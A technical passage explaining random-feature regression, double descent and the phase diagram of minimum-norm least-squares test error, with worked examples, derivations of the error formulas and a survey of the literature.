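# Random-feature regression and the phases of its least-squares solutions

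## Least squares, random features and what counts as a phase

Random-feature regression predicts a number from an input, which is a list of d numbers. A fixed random map turns each input into p new numbers, the random features. Ordinary least squares then fits only the p weights that combine these features into a prediction. The method was introduced in 2007 to save computing time. Theorists later took it up because it is one of the simplest models whose error on new data behaves in a way also seen in large neural networks. The error rises to a sharp peak when the model has just enough weights to fit all n training samples exactly, then falls again as more weights are added. The error follows a different formula on each side of the peak, and researchers call the two sides phases, a term borrowed from physics.

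### The least-squares fit

Let Z be the n × p feature matrix whose row i holds the features of sample i. The labels form a vector y, and a weight vector w produces the predictions Zw. The training error is the mean squared gap between predictions and labels on the n samples, $\frac{1}{n}\|y-Zw\|^2$. The test error is the same average over new samples from the same distribution. Some authors measure it against the noisy labels of the new samples and others against the noise-free values. The first version is larger by a constant, the variance of the label noise.

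Least squares picks the w with the lowest training error. Where many weight vectors tie, the usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, the one among them with the smallest sum of squares. One expression covers every case, $w = Z^{+}y$, where $Z^{+}$ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse of Z. Lafon and Thomas (2024), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, write it out for a matrix of full rank, that is, one with no redundant rows or columns beyond what its shape forces:

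- fewer weights than samples (p < n): $Z^{+} = (Z^{T}Z)^{-1}Z^{T}$
- equal numbers (p = n): $Z^{+} = Z^{-1}$
- more weights than samples (p > n): $Z^{+} = Z^{T}(ZZ^{T})^{-1}$

A common variant adds a ridge penalty, which penalises large weights. It minimises $\frac{1}{n}\|y-Zw\|^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2$ for some λ > 0, and its solution, $(Z^{T}Z + n\lambda I)^{-1}Z^{T}y$, is unique for any n and p. As λ shrinks to zero, this solution approaches the minimum-norm solution $Z^{+}y$, which statisticians therefore also call "ridgeless".

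### Two samples by hand

Suppose two samples both have true label 2, but noise changes their recorded labels to 1 and 3. Three features are available. The constant feature is 1 on both samples, the faint feature is 0 on the first and 0.1 on the second, and the strong feature is 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The test point has true label 2, and all three of its features equal 1.

With the constant feature alone, there are two equations and one weight. Since $Z^{T}Z = 2$ and $Z^{T}y = 4$, the least-squares weight is $w = 2$, the average of the labels. Adding the faint feature gives two equations in two unknowns, $w_1 = 1$ and $w_1 + 0.1w_2 = 3$, whose only solution is $(1, 20)$. Adding the strong feature gives a third unknown, and infinitely many weight vectors fit both labels. One of them is $(1, 20, 0)$, the previous solution with a zero added at the end, but the minimum-norm solution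 has a far smaller norm.

| Features | p | Fitted weights | Training error | Sum of squared weights | Prediction at the new point (truth: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| constant, faint | 2 | 1, 20 | 0 | 401 | 21 |
| constant, faint, strong | 3 | 1, 0.20, 1.98 | 0 | 4.96 | 3.18 |

The one-weight fit looks better than it should here because the two noise terms happen to cancel. The jump at p = 2 is more important. An exact fit must account for a gap of 2 between the labels using a feature that differs by only 0.1, so it needs a weight of 20, and a new point with an ordinary value of that feature gets an absurd prediction. A third column lets the fit account for the same gap with a stronger feature. Adding columns can never raise the minimum norm of an exact fit, because the old solution padded with zeros is still available. A small ridge penalty also reduces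 the jump. With λ = 0.05, the two-feature weights become (1.86, 1.04) and the prediction drops from 21 to 2.90, but the training error rises from 0 to 0.91.

The 0.1 was contrived, but random data also tend to produce a faint direction just when p = n. *Double Descent Demystified*, an ICLR Blogposts tutorial on ordinary linear regression, explains this geometrically. A single sample varies along one direction. The next sample probably overlaps with it, which leaves less variation in the new direction, and each later sample adds a direction with still less. When the samples have just filled all p directions, the last is likely to have very little variation. Further samples then increase the variation in that direction.

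The same tutorial turns this into algebra. Write Z as a sum over its singular modes, each with a strength $\sigma_r > 0$, a direction $v_r$ among the features and a direction $u_r$ among the samples, and let e stand for the part of the labels that even the best possible weights cannot explain. For a new point with features z, the prediction error contains the sum

$$\sum_r \frac{1}{\sigma_r}\,(z\cdot v_r)\,(u_r\cdot e)$$

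on both sides of p = n. For p > n a further term appears, for the part of the truth that lies in directions no sample reached. In the hand example with two features the weaker mode has a strength of about 0.07, and dividing by it is what produces an error of 19. The division does harm only if the new point extends along the weak direction and the unexplained part of the labels does too. On three real datasets and one synthetic one, the tutorial's authors removed these ingredients one at a time, and the peak shrank or vanished each time.

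### Why gradient descent finds the minimum-norm solution

Practitioners often fit weights by gradient descent, a long run of small corrections, and never compute a pseudoinverse. For least squares each step is

$$w \leftarrow w + t\,Z^{T}(y - Zw).$$

*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof that gradient descent converges to the minimum-norm least-squares solution if it starts from w = 0 and the step size t is at most one over the largest eigenvalue of $Z^{T}Z$. Each update is $Z^{T}$ times a vector, which is a combination of the rows of Z, so the weights stay in the span of those rows. That span contains exactly one least-squares solution. Any other solution differs from it by a vector orthogonal to every row, which leaves the training predictions unchanged and increases the norm, so the solution in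 the span has the minimum norm.

In the three-feature example, the rows are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.1, 1), so any combination of them gives the strong feature ten times the weight of the faint one. The only such combination that fits both labels is (1, 0.198, 1.980). But the solution reached also depends on the starting point. Lafon and Thomas follow the steps mode by mode and find that any part of the initial weights orthogonal to the rows never changes.

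### The peak before it had a name

Researchers observed this peak long before it became famous through neural networks. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to 1989, when Vallet and co-workers trained classifiers by minimum-norm regression on artificial data and plotted the error against the number of samples. A year later Opper and co-workers gave a first theory, proving that in particular settings, as the number of weights goes to infinity, the error improves as soon as the ratio of samples to weights moves away from one. In 1998 Skurichina and Duin improved a classifier with as many weights as samples by adding random features. Duin's error curves on real data, from 2000, look much like the modern ones.

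The older word for this shape was "peaking". *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) uses it only for curves plotted against n, and calls those plotted against the number of features "feature curves". Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal introduced "double descent" in 2019 as a name for the shape in feature curves, and people now use it for both kinds. Their paper, which also reported the shape in two-layer networks and random forests, presented it as something earlier work had overlooked, and the letter by Loog and colleagues corrects this. Mainstream statistics did overlook part of the curve, however. Breiman and Freedman worked out the error of least squares with Gaussian inputs in 1983, but only for p ≤ n, as Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020) note in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, so their analysis did not cover the second descent.

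Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, shows double descent in both a linear random-feature model and a deep image network, and concludes that the phenomenon is not peculiar to neural networks. The history of double descent supports this conclusion. However, not every method with many weights has a peak. In Duin's experiments, a linear support vector machine, which does not minimise squared error, behaved monotonically throughout.

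### Random features as a shortcut and as a network

A kernel method uses a function k(x, x′) that scores how similar two inputs are, and its prediction at x is a weighted sum of the scores between x and the n training inputs. Such methods can approximate any function given enough data, but they work with an n-by-n table of scores, and in 2007 training one on half a million samples could take days. That year, Rahimi and Recht's *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* proposed replacing the scores with inner products of random features.

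The random Fourier feature method applies to kernels that depend only on the difference x − x′. By Bochner's theorem, such a kernel, suitably scaled, is the Fourier transform of a probability distribution. For the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2}$, that distribution is the standard Gaussian. The user draws D frequency vectors ω from the distribution and computes cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x) for each, scaled by $1/\sqrt{D}$, which gives p = 2D features. The inner product of two feature vectors is then the average of cos(ω·(x − x′)) over the D draws, and its expected value is k(x, x′). For a given pair of inputs, the probability that this average differs from k(x, x′) by more than ε is at most $2e^{-D\varepsilon^2/2}$, so with 1,000 frequencies an error above 0.1 has a probability under 1.4 per cent. The user then runs ridge regression on the features.

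In Rahimi and Recht's tests on a census-income dataset of 32,000 samples, Fourier features with 500 frequencies gave a 14.9 per cent error after 9 seconds, while an exact support vector machine gave 15.1 per cent after 7 minutes. On a forest-cover dataset of 522,000 samples, the Fourier features gave an 11.6 per cent error after 71 minutes, while the exact method gave 2.2 per cent after 44 hours. A different random map, which sorts inputs into random grids, matched the 2.2 per cent. All of these Fourier-feature runs used a ridge penalty and had p less than a tenth of n, so none came near the peak.

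Theorists view the same model as a neural network with p hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the d inputs and applies an activation function φ, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. An output layer then takes a weighted sum of the results. Rocks and Mehta (2020), in *Memorizing without overfitting*, draw the first-layer weights from a Gaussian distribution and train only the output layer. The random features are nonlinear if φ is ReLU or a cosine. Without φ, they are linear, a random matrix times the input, so at most d of them can be linearly independent, however large p is.

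Freezing the first layer makes the model solvable for two reasons. First, the training error becomes quadratic in the remaining weights, and $Z^{+}y$ minimizes it. If both layers were trained, the first-layer weights would be inside φ and its output would be multiplied by the output weights, so the error would be a complicated function with no formula for its minimum. Second, the frozen weights are independent of the training data, so Z depends on two random matrices with known distributions, and its typical singular values can be calculated.

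Random features have a further advantage over plain regression, where p equals d and adding weights changes the problem. Rocks and Mehta stress that random features separate p from d, so p can grow while the data stay fixed.

Training all the layers of a wide network can lead to the same kind of regression. If training moves each weight only slightly from its random start, a first-order expansion around that start describes the network well. Hastie and colleagues point out that fitting this expansion is linear regression on random features, which are the gradients of the network's output with respect to its initial weights. This is the idea behind the neural tangent kernel, and it holds only in the "lazy" regime, where the network's internal features barely change.

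### Bias, variance and phases

Textbooks split the test error by imagining many training sets from the same source. At a given input, the bias is the average prediction over all those sets minus the true value, and the variance is the spread of the predictions around their average. Then

$$\text{test error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{label noise},$$

with the first two terms averaged over inputs. The hand example shows the split at work. Keep its features, redraw only the label noise, with variance σ², and look at the new point. The bias is zero for all three fits, while the variance is 0.5σ² with one feature, 181σ² with two and 1.19σ² with three. In the classical account bias falls and variance rises as a model grows, which yields a U-shaped error curve with its best point somewhere in the middle. The random first layer complicates matters, since one has to decide whether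 its randomness belongs to the variance, and authors have decided differently.

The word "phase" needs a limit. Physicists speak of sharp transitions only for systems with infinitely many particles, and the counterpart here is the proportional limit, in which n, d and p all go to infinity while their ratios stay fixed. Hastie and colleagues give the simplest case, plain regression on p independent features of unit variance. Let γ = p/n, let r² be the squared length of the true weight vector and σ² the noise variance. The test error, without the noise in the new labels, tends to

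$$\sigma^2\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\ \ (\gamma<1), \qquad r^2\Big(1-\frac{1}{\gamma}\Big)+\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1}\ \ (\gamma>1).$$

With r² = 5 and σ² = 1 this gives a test error of 1 at γ = 0.5, 9 at γ = 0.9, about 10.5 at γ = 1.1 and 3.5 at γ = 2. Each formula holds throughout one phase, and γ = 1 is the boundary between the phases. Rocks and Mehta show that the training error also changes form there. For a linear truth, it is σ²(1 − γ) below the boundary and zero above it. The boundary is therefore an interpolation threshold, the ratio of features to samples at which the training error first reaches zero. The test error need not peak at this threshold. When σ² = 0, it is zero up to γ = 1 and r²(1 − 1/γ) beyond it, so it has a kink at the boundary but does not diverge.

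A plot from a real, finite dataset has a tall, rounded peak where the limiting curve has an infinite spike. Hastie and colleagues plot simulations with n = 200 against their limiting curves. Rocks and Mehta use 512 samples and a tiny ridge penalty, and average at least 1,000 runs for each plotted point. They report that their formulas agree extremely well with simulation even for sizes between about ten and a thousand.

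Belkin and colleagues give an exact finite-size formula for Gaussian inputs and no penalty, which qualifies the limiting result. When the features in use carry the whole signal and p ≤ n − 2, the expected test error, here including the noise in the new labels, is σ²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)). At n = 200 and p = 190 that is 22.1σ², where the limit gives 20σ². But at p = n − 1, n and n + 1 the expected error is infinite even for a small dataset, because rare, nearly singular matrices produce errors large enough to make the average infinite. Any single fit still has a finite error, and any positive penalty makes the average finite too, since the squared length of the penalised weights never exceeds $\|y\|^2/(n\lambda)$.

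Random-feature regression depends on two ratios, p/n and d/n, so its phases are regions of a plane separated by curves. Plain regression has only one ratio, and its two phases are intervals on a line.

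## Exact solution for linear features: three phases and three boundaries

For linear random features, the test error at every point of this plane follows from the algebra of ordinary regression and a few facts about random subspaces. As before, r² and σ² are the signal and noise variances, but the test error now includes the noise in the test labels. A model that always predicts zero has an error of r² + σ², and no model can have an error below σ².

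### How ordinary regression amplifies noise

In ordinary regression with n samples of p < n independent Gaussian inputs of unit variance, the fitted weights differ from the true ones by $(X^{T}X)^{-1}X^{T}e$, where X is the n × p matrix of inputs and e is the label noise. The inputs of a new sample are also independent with unit variance, so the expected squared error of its prediction is the squared length of this difference. Averaged over the noise, the error is σ² times the trace of $(X^{T}X)^{-1}$.

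Each diagonal entry has a geometric meaning. Take column j of X and subtract everything that the other p − 1 columns can reproduce. The j-th diagonal entry is one over the squared length of the remainder. The column began with n independent Gaussian entries and the subtraction removes p − 1 directions, so the squared length behaves like a sum of k = n − p + 1 squared standard Gaussians. The reciprocal of such a sum has mean 1/(k − 2), which makes each entry 1/(n − p − 1) on average. Adding the p entries, and then the noise in the new label, gives the finite-size formula quoted earlier:

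$$\sigma^2\Big(1+\frac{p}{n-p-1}\Big)=\sigma^2\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}.$$

With 101 samples, the noise multiplier is 2 at 50 inputs, 10 at 90 and 100 at 99.

The derivation also shows why the expected error is infinite at p = n − 1 and p = n. There k is 2 or 1, and a sum of one or two squared Gaussians is close to zero often enough that its reciprocal has no finite mean. The column with almost nothing left over has the same effect as the faint feature in the two-sample example. Away from the threshold, the expected error is a fair guide to the error on a single dataset. Belkin and colleagues bound the probability that the error of one fit is far from the expected error. Their bound shrinks exponentially as the dataset grows, though it weakens as p/n approaches 1.

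For p > n the noise term keeps its form with n and p exchanged. The matrix to invert is now $XX^{T}$, which is n × n, and each diagonal entry of its inverse has mean 1/(p − n − 1). But the fit also loses signal. The minimum-norm solution lies in the span of the n training inputs, so even with noise-free labels it recovers only the part of the true weight vector inside that span. For Gaussian inputs the span is a random n-dimensional subspace of a p-dimensional space, and on average it contains a share n/p of the vector's squared length. For p ≥ n + 2 the expected test error is therefore

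$$r^2\Big(1-\frac{n}{p}\Big)+\sigma^2\,\frac{p-1}{p-n-1}.$$

In the proportional limit, with γ = p/n, the two expressions become the formulas already given for plain regression, plus σ² for the noise in the new labels. Hastie and colleagues prove these limits when the entries of X are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero, unit variance and a finite moment of order slightly above four, so the inputs need not be Gaussian.

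*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) reaches the same limits by random matrix theory and interprets the lost signal as the effect of an implicit ridge penalty. Above the threshold, fitting n samples with no penalty gives, on average, the same weights as fitting unlimited data with a ridge penalty of p/n − 1. These are the true weights multiplied by n/p, so the minimum-norm rule shrinks the signal. *The Distribution of Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolators* (Han and Xu, 2026) extends this equivalence from the average to the whole distribution of the fitted weights, and its theorem also covers non-Gaussian inputs.

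### When the error has a second minimum

Beyond the threshold, the lost signal grows with p while the amplified noise shrinks. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives

$$\frac{\gamma-1}{\gamma}=\frac{\sigma}{r},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \gamma=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}}-1},$$

where SNR = r²/σ² is the signal-to-noise ratio. The left side of the first equation is always below 1 when γ > 1, so a solution exists only if the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds 1. At a ratio of 10 (r² = 10, σ² = 1) the minimum lies at γ = 1.46, and the error there is 6.3, against 11 for predicting zero. Substituting the solution back shows that the error at the minimum is always 2rσ, which beats predicting zero by (r − σ)². As the ratio falls towards 1, the minimum moves off to infinity and its advantage vanishes. At or below 1 the error only declines towards r² + σ² from above, and no interpolating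 fit of any size does as well as ignoring the data.

Even with a strong signal, there is a band around the threshold where ignoring the data gives lower error than fitting it. Hastie and colleagues put the edges of this band at γ = SNR/(SNR + 1) and γ = SNR/(SNR − 1), which are 0.91 and 1.11 for an SNR of 10. The second minimum is only local in this model. The error is lowest at small γ, where there are many samples per input and it comes close to σ².

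This curve also doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because the prediction problem changes along it. Bach (2023) raises this objection to most of the analysis by Hastie and colleagues in *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections*. With p inputs the true model has p weights, so each point on the curve belongs to a different problem.

Belkin and colleagues avoid this by fixing a pool of D Gaussian inputs, all of which influence the label, and regressing on a random subset of p of them. The omitted inputs are independent of those kept, so their contribution to the labels is indistinguishable from noise. This contribution has average variance r²(1 − p/D), and the multiplier applies to it as well as to σ². In their example, with n = 40, D = 100, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.04, the error is 1.04 with no inputs, becomes infinite around p = 40 and falls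 to its minimum of 0.67 with all 100. This result depends on the subset being random. If an analyst can rank the inputs by importance and add the strongest first, the best model has p ≤ n, as in the classical account.

### Putting a random matrix in between

Rocks and Mehta (2022), in *Bias-variance decomposition of overparameterized regression with random linear features*, keep the d inputs and the true function fixed. Their model mixes the inputs at random, turning an input x into the p features $W^{T}x$, where W is a d × p matrix of independent Gaussian entries. The feature matrix is Z = XW, where X is now n × d, and least squares fits the p weights w. Since $w\cdot W^{T}x = x\cdot Ww$, every such model is a linear function of the original inputs, with weights b = Ww.

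The rank of Z is the smallest of n, d and p, and the formula for the error depends on which of the three is smallest.

**The features are fewest (p < d and p < n).** The vector b must lie in the span of the p columns of W, a random p-dimensional subspace of d-dimensional space. On average this subspace contains a share p/d of the signal variance, and the model cannot express the remaining r²(1 − p/d). For Gaussian inputs the missed part of the signal is uncorrelated with every feature, and hence independent of them all. The problem is therefore ordinary regression on p inputs with a noise variance of r²(1 − p/d) + σ². The features are correlated with one another, unlike the inputs in the derivation above, but this makes no difference. With p < n, an invertible remixing of the features leaves the least-squares predictions unchanged, so the same multiplier applies:

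$$\text{test error}=\frac{r^2(1-p/d)+\sigma^2}{1-p/n}.$$

At finite size the factor 1/(1 − p/n) becomes (n − 1)/(n − p − 1), exactly as before.

Adding features shrinks the missed signal and enlarges the multiplier. One might expect the balance to tip somewhere in the middle and produce the classical U-shape, but it never does. The derivative with respect to p/n is

$$\frac{r^2(1-n/d)+\sigma^2}{(1-p/n)^2},$$

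whose sign does not depend on p. The error falls throughout the phase if d/n is below SNR/(SNR + 1) and rises throughout if it is above. Rocks and Mehta note that the model lacks a full double descent, and they describe the error as falling steadily whenever d < n. Their own formula is slightly less kind. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 and d/n = 0.95, the error climbs from 11 with almost no features to 20 at p = d.

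**The input dimension is smallest (d < p and d < n).** W has full row rank, so b can be any vector, and least squares on the features finds the same b as least squares on the inputs. Infinitely many weight vectors w give this b, but they all make the same prediction for every input, so choosing the minimum-norm w has no effect. The test error is σ²/(1 − d/n), which does not depend on p.

The training error is σ²(1 − d/n), which is positive however many weights the model has. With 200 samples, 100 inputs and 2,000 random features, the model has ten times as many weights as samples, but the training error is still σ²/2. Interpolation with linear features therefore requires both the number of weights and d to exceed n.

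**The samples are fewest (n < d and n < p).** The model fits every label exactly. We can split b into a part inside the span of the n training inputs and a part outside it. The labels determine the inside part, which is the minimum-norm solution of ordinary regression on the d inputs, with limiting error r²(1 − n/d) + σ²/(1 − n/d).

The outside part has no effect on the training predictions. Ordinary minimum-norm regression sets it to zero, but random-feature regression generally does not. The fitted w depends only on how W acts on the training inputs, while the outside part of b depends also on how W acts on directions orthogonal to them. These two actions of W are independent when W is Gaussian, so the outside part is a random vector unrelated to the truth, and its squared length adds directly to the error.

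Its size is easy to find. Let the entries of W have variance 1/p. Each of the d − n outside coordinates then has variance $\|w\|^2/p$, and $\|w\|^2$ averages p/(p − n − 1) times the squared length of the inside part. Hastie and colleagues give the limit of that squared length as r²n/d + σ²n/(d − n). The random part therefore adds

$$\frac{d-n}{p-n}\Big(r^2\frac{n}{d}+\sigma^2\frac{n}{d-n}\Big)=\frac{n}{p-n}\Big(r^2\Big(1-\frac nd\Big)+\sigma^2\Big).$$

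Together with the error of ordinary regression on d inputs, this gives the formula of Rocks and Mehta:

$$\text{test error}=r^2\,\frac{1-n/d}{1-n/p}+\sigma^2\Big(1+\frac{1}{d/n-1}+\frac{1}{p/n-1}\Big).$$

The noise multiplier is symmetric in d and p, but the signal term grows with d and shrinks with p. As p increases, the whole expression falls steadily towards the error of ordinary regression on the d inputs, so it has no second minimum in p.

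The random part of b can add a lot of error. Let d = p = 2n, with r² = 10 and σ² = 1. Ordinary regression has an error of 7, while the random-feature model has an error of 13, which is worse than predicting zero. W is invertible, so both models can express the same functions, but they choose different interpolating solutions. Ordinary regression picks the one with the shortest b and the random-feature model picks the one with the shortest w, and a random W changes which solution is shortest. Below the threshold, the solution is unique, so the same invertible W would change nothing. In the interpolating phase, the random-feature model can beat predicting zero only if p exceeds d and the signal is strong enough.

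### A worked example

The test errors below are for r² = 10 and σ² = 1. Rocks and Mehta plot errors at the same two values of d/n and the same signal-to-noise ratio, and divide every error by the label variance, 11.

| d/n | p/n | Smallest count | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | p | 4.5 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | p | 1.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | p = d | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | d | 0.5 | 2 |
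| 4 | 0.5 | p | 4.9 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 1 | p = n | 0 | diverges |
| 4 | 2 | n | 0 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 10 | n | 0 | 9.8 |
| 4 | no limit | n | 0 | 8.8 |

With half as many inputs as samples (d = n/2), each extra feature helps until p = d. Beyond that the curve is flat, including at p = n.

With four times as many inputs as samples, the error starts near 11, the error of predicting zero. It rises with every added feature, diverges at p = n, and then falls, but it does not return to 11 until p reaches about 4.9n. Most of the second descent in this case reverses the earlier increase. With 100 samples and 400 inputs, for example, it takes nearly 500 random features to do better than predicting zero, and no number of features brings the error below 8.8.

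The same formulas describe how test error changes when the model stays fixed and the dataset grows. With d = 400 and p = 800, increasing the number of samples from 200 to 360 raises the test error from 9.0 to 12.6. The error is infinite in the limit at 400 samples, then falls to 3 at 600 and 2 at 800. The peak therefore occurs at n = d, when the model still has two weights per sample, rather than at n = p, when samples and weights are equal in number.

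The results so far assume that the noise-free label is linear in the inputs. Rocks and Mehta also allow it to be a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of the inputs. They split this function into its best linear approximation and a remainder, and the variance of the remainder is added to σ² in every formula. For example, if the label is the sign of the weighted sum, +1 or −1, a linear function can account for 2/π, or 64 per cent, of the variance. The other 36 per cent acts as noise even though the inputs fully determine the label, so the effective signal-to-noise ratio is 1.75.

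### The phase diagram and its boundaries

With p/n on the horizontal axis and d/n on the vertical axis, the interpolating phase is the region where both ratios exceed 1. The remaining region is L-shaped, and the diagonal p = d divides it from the origin to (1, 1). Above the diagonal, p is the smallest of n, p and d, and below it, d is the smallest. All three boundaries meet at (1, 1).

| Boundary | Where it runs | Matrix that becomes square | Test error there |
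|---|---|---|---|
| p = n | d > n | the product XW | diverges, even without label noise |
| d = n | p > n | the inputs X | diverges if the labels contain noise |
| p = d | both below n | the random map W | stays finite, with a kink |

A large random matrix with independent entries has a spectral gap unless it is square. In ordinary regression, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of $X^{T}X/n$ tends to $(1-\sqrt{\gamma})^2$, which is 0.086 at γ = 0.5, 0.0026 at γ = 0.9 and zero at γ = 1. The gap closes because the last column of a square matrix has only one direction outside the span of the others, which is also the geometric reason behind the noise multiplier. Rocks and Mehta use the fact that the gap closes only for square matrices to identify the source of each boundary.

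At p = n with d > n, the product Z = XW is square and has full rank, so some of its singular values are tiny. Least squares divides by them, and whatever the features cannot explain enters the weights at enormous magnification. That includes the missed signal. Close to the boundary, on either side, the error is approximately

$$\frac{r^2(1-n/d)+\sigma^2}{|1-p/n|},$$

so it diverges even when σ² = 0. Ordinary regression on all the relevant inputs has no divergence without noise. In their companion paper, which treats ordinary regression and nonlinear features, Rocks and Mehta put this as a general point, that a biased model can overfit noise-free data because it interprets signal as noise.

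If d < n, the matrix Z is still square at p = n, but its rank is only d. Its other n − d singular values are exactly zero, and the pseudoinverse leaves them at zero. The damage comes only from inverting tiny nonzero singular values, so the boundary at p = n stops at d = n.

At d = n with p > n, the square matrix is X. By chance, the training inputs hardly vary along some direction, so the fit has almost no information for estimating the weight in that direction. New inputs vary along it as much as along any other. The fit amplifies only the noise here, because the missed signal r²(1 − n/d) vanishes as d approaches n. This boundary also disappears for p < n, because the p columns of W then pick out too few directions to preserve the nearly constant direction in X.

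The test error stays finite at the boundary p = d, unlike at the other two, even though the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of $Z^{T}Z$ goes to zero at all three. At p = d, W is square and nearly singular. If W shrinks one input direction by a factor of 1,000, the fitted weight must be 1,000 times larger to compensate. W also shrinks new inputs along that direction by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. There is no such cancellation when the training inputs X vary little along a direction, because new inputs can still vary normally along it.

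The weights do diverge as p falls toward d. In the worked example with d/n = 0.5, and with entries of W of variance 1/p, the sum of squared weights is about 15 at p = 2n, 121 at p = 0.55n and 1,111 at p = 0.505n. The test error is 2 at all three, so large weights are not a sign of poor prediction here.

Rocks and Mehta give these near-singularities a common measure, the susceptibility

$$\nu=\frac1p\,\mathrm{Tr}\,(\lambda I+Z^{T}Z)^{-1},$$

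where λ is the ridge penalty, here without the factor n. It measures how far the fitted weights move in response to a small push on the gradient of the training loss. For small λ it splits into two parts, ν ≈ ν₋₁/λ + ν₀. The coefficient ν₋₁ is the share of surplus weights, those beyond the number needed for the lowest training error. It equals the share of zero eigenvalues of $Z^{T}Z$, which is the largest of 0, 1 − d/p and 1 − n/p. For d/n = 0.5 and p/n = 2, three quarters of the weights are surplus.

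The coefficient ν₀ is the average of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues, with each zero eigenvalue contributing zero, and it diverges on all three boundaries. The susceptibility therefore locates every phase boundary but doesn't show which ones matter for prediction. Determining that requires the further argument about which matrix causes the divergence and whether new data pass through it. An activation function gives Z directions beyond the d that the inputs supply, which extends the boundary at p = n to every d and removes the other two.

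Rocks and Mehta attribute the divergence entirely to variance, and their bias is finite everywhere. Others define bias and variance differently and so attribute the divergence differently, but the total error does not depend on these definitions.

### What the cavity method assumes

Rocks and Mehta derived their formulas with the zero-temperature cavity method, which physicists developed for disordered systems, rather than from random subspaces. They first wrote the conditions for the best fit as four sets of equations, each linear in X and W. They then added one sample, one input coordinate and one feature to an already large problem and worked out how the existing solution shifts. Each addition changes each existing quantity only slightly, so a first-order expansion is enough, and the susceptibilities are its coefficients.

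Two approximations close the calculation. The expansion produces sums over very many nearly independent terms, and the central limit theorem replaces each with a Gaussian variable. Then the added sample, input and feature must have the same statistics as those already present. This gives equations in which every average depends on the others. As λ goes to zero, they reduce to

$$\chi\,\Big(\chi-\Big(1-\frac dn\Big)\Big)\Big(\chi-\Big(1-\frac pn\Big)\Big)=0,$$

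where χ is the share of the n sample directions that the model cannot fit.

The equation has three solutions, 0, 1 − d/n and 1 − p/n, one for each phase. Rocks and Mehta select the right one at each point by requiring all mean squares to be positive. The right one is always the largest, consistent with Z having rank min(n, d, p). A positive ridge penalty adds terms that merge the three solutions into one smooth curve, so the boundaries are sharp only in the ridgeless limit.

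The same equations imply that the training error is χ² times the test error. In the first row of the worked example, χ is 0.75 and 4.5 = 0.75² × 8. Since χ depends only on the features and the penalty, which the analyst has, the test error can be estimated from the training error without knowing r², σ² or the truth. Statisticians call this estimate generalized cross-validation, and *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* derives it for ridge regression in general. In the interpolating phase both χ and the training error are zero, so one has to compute the estimate with a small penalty and let the penalty shrink toward zero.

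The cavity calculation is exact in the proportional limit if its assumptions hold, but it is not a proof. It assumes that an average over the entries of one large system equals the average over all systems of the same kind, which physicists call self-averaging. The companion paper adds a replica-symmetric ansatz, roughly the assumption that the solutions form a single cluster rather than many unrelated ones. Rocks and Mehta confirmed that assumption numerically. It is mild here because a squared error with a ridge penalty has only one minimum.

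### How well the formulas hold up

Rocks and Mehta checked the formulas across the whole plane using the simulation set-up from their companion paper, with a linear truth and a signal-to-noise ratio of 10. For points exactly on a boundary, they raised the number of runs from 1,000 to 150,000 because rare near-singular matrices dominate the average there. The simulated errors follow the calculated ones in all three phases. For the eigenvalue spectra, they used 4,096 samples and averaged over 10 to 80 matrices per plot.

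These simulations use the same Gaussian inputs, Gaussian map and noise model as the theory, so they test only the algebra and whether a few hundred samples are enough for the limit to apply. The subspace argument above is at least as strong a check on these points, because with Gaussian inputs, a Gaussian map and a linear truth it requires neither self-averaging nor a large system.

Bach's theorem provides a check that does not assume Gaussian variables. It covers minimum-norm least squares after a random projection, which is the same model, and requires only that the entries of the data and of the projection be independent with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The proof uses random matrix theory and takes the limit over X and W one after the other. The theorem also allows inputs with unequal variances. If all the variances are equal and d > n, its expressions reduce to those of Rocks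 and Mehta on both sides of p = n, after adding the noise in the new labels to Bach's error.

Bach's experiments used projections with random ±1 entries, 200 samples and 400 inputs of unequal variance, and averaged the results over 20 datasets and 20 projections. The theoretical curve tracks the simulated one. Unlike the curves for equal variances, it shows full double descent, with a dip before p = n and a second descent after it. The equal variances of the inputs are therefore why the model of Rocks and Mehta lacks the first dip. When a few input directions account for most of the variance, a small number of random features can capture much of the signal before the noise multiplier becomes large.

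## Limit theorems for nonlinear random features

Linear random features can produce only linear functions of the inputs, so adding more stops helping once p reaches d. A nonlinear activation function removes this limit, but the features are then no longer a projection of the inputs, so the subspace argument of the previous section no longer applies. In *The generalization error of random features regression*, Mei and Montanari (2019) replaced that argument with a limit theorem for ridge regression on nonlinear features. They present their model as the first solvable one that shows a complete double descent without ad hoc assumptions about misspecification.

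### The model

Each input is a uniformly random point on a sphere of radius √d in d dimensions, so every coordinate has unit variance, as with the Gaussian inputs earlier. The p feature vectors θ₁, …, θ_p are independent random points on the same sphere. The j-th feature of an input x is φ(θ_j·x/√d), where φ is the activation function, and the fit minimises

$$\frac1n\|y-Zw\|^2+\lambda\,\frac pd\,\|w\|^2 .$$

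The factor p/d keeps the penalty comparable as features are added.

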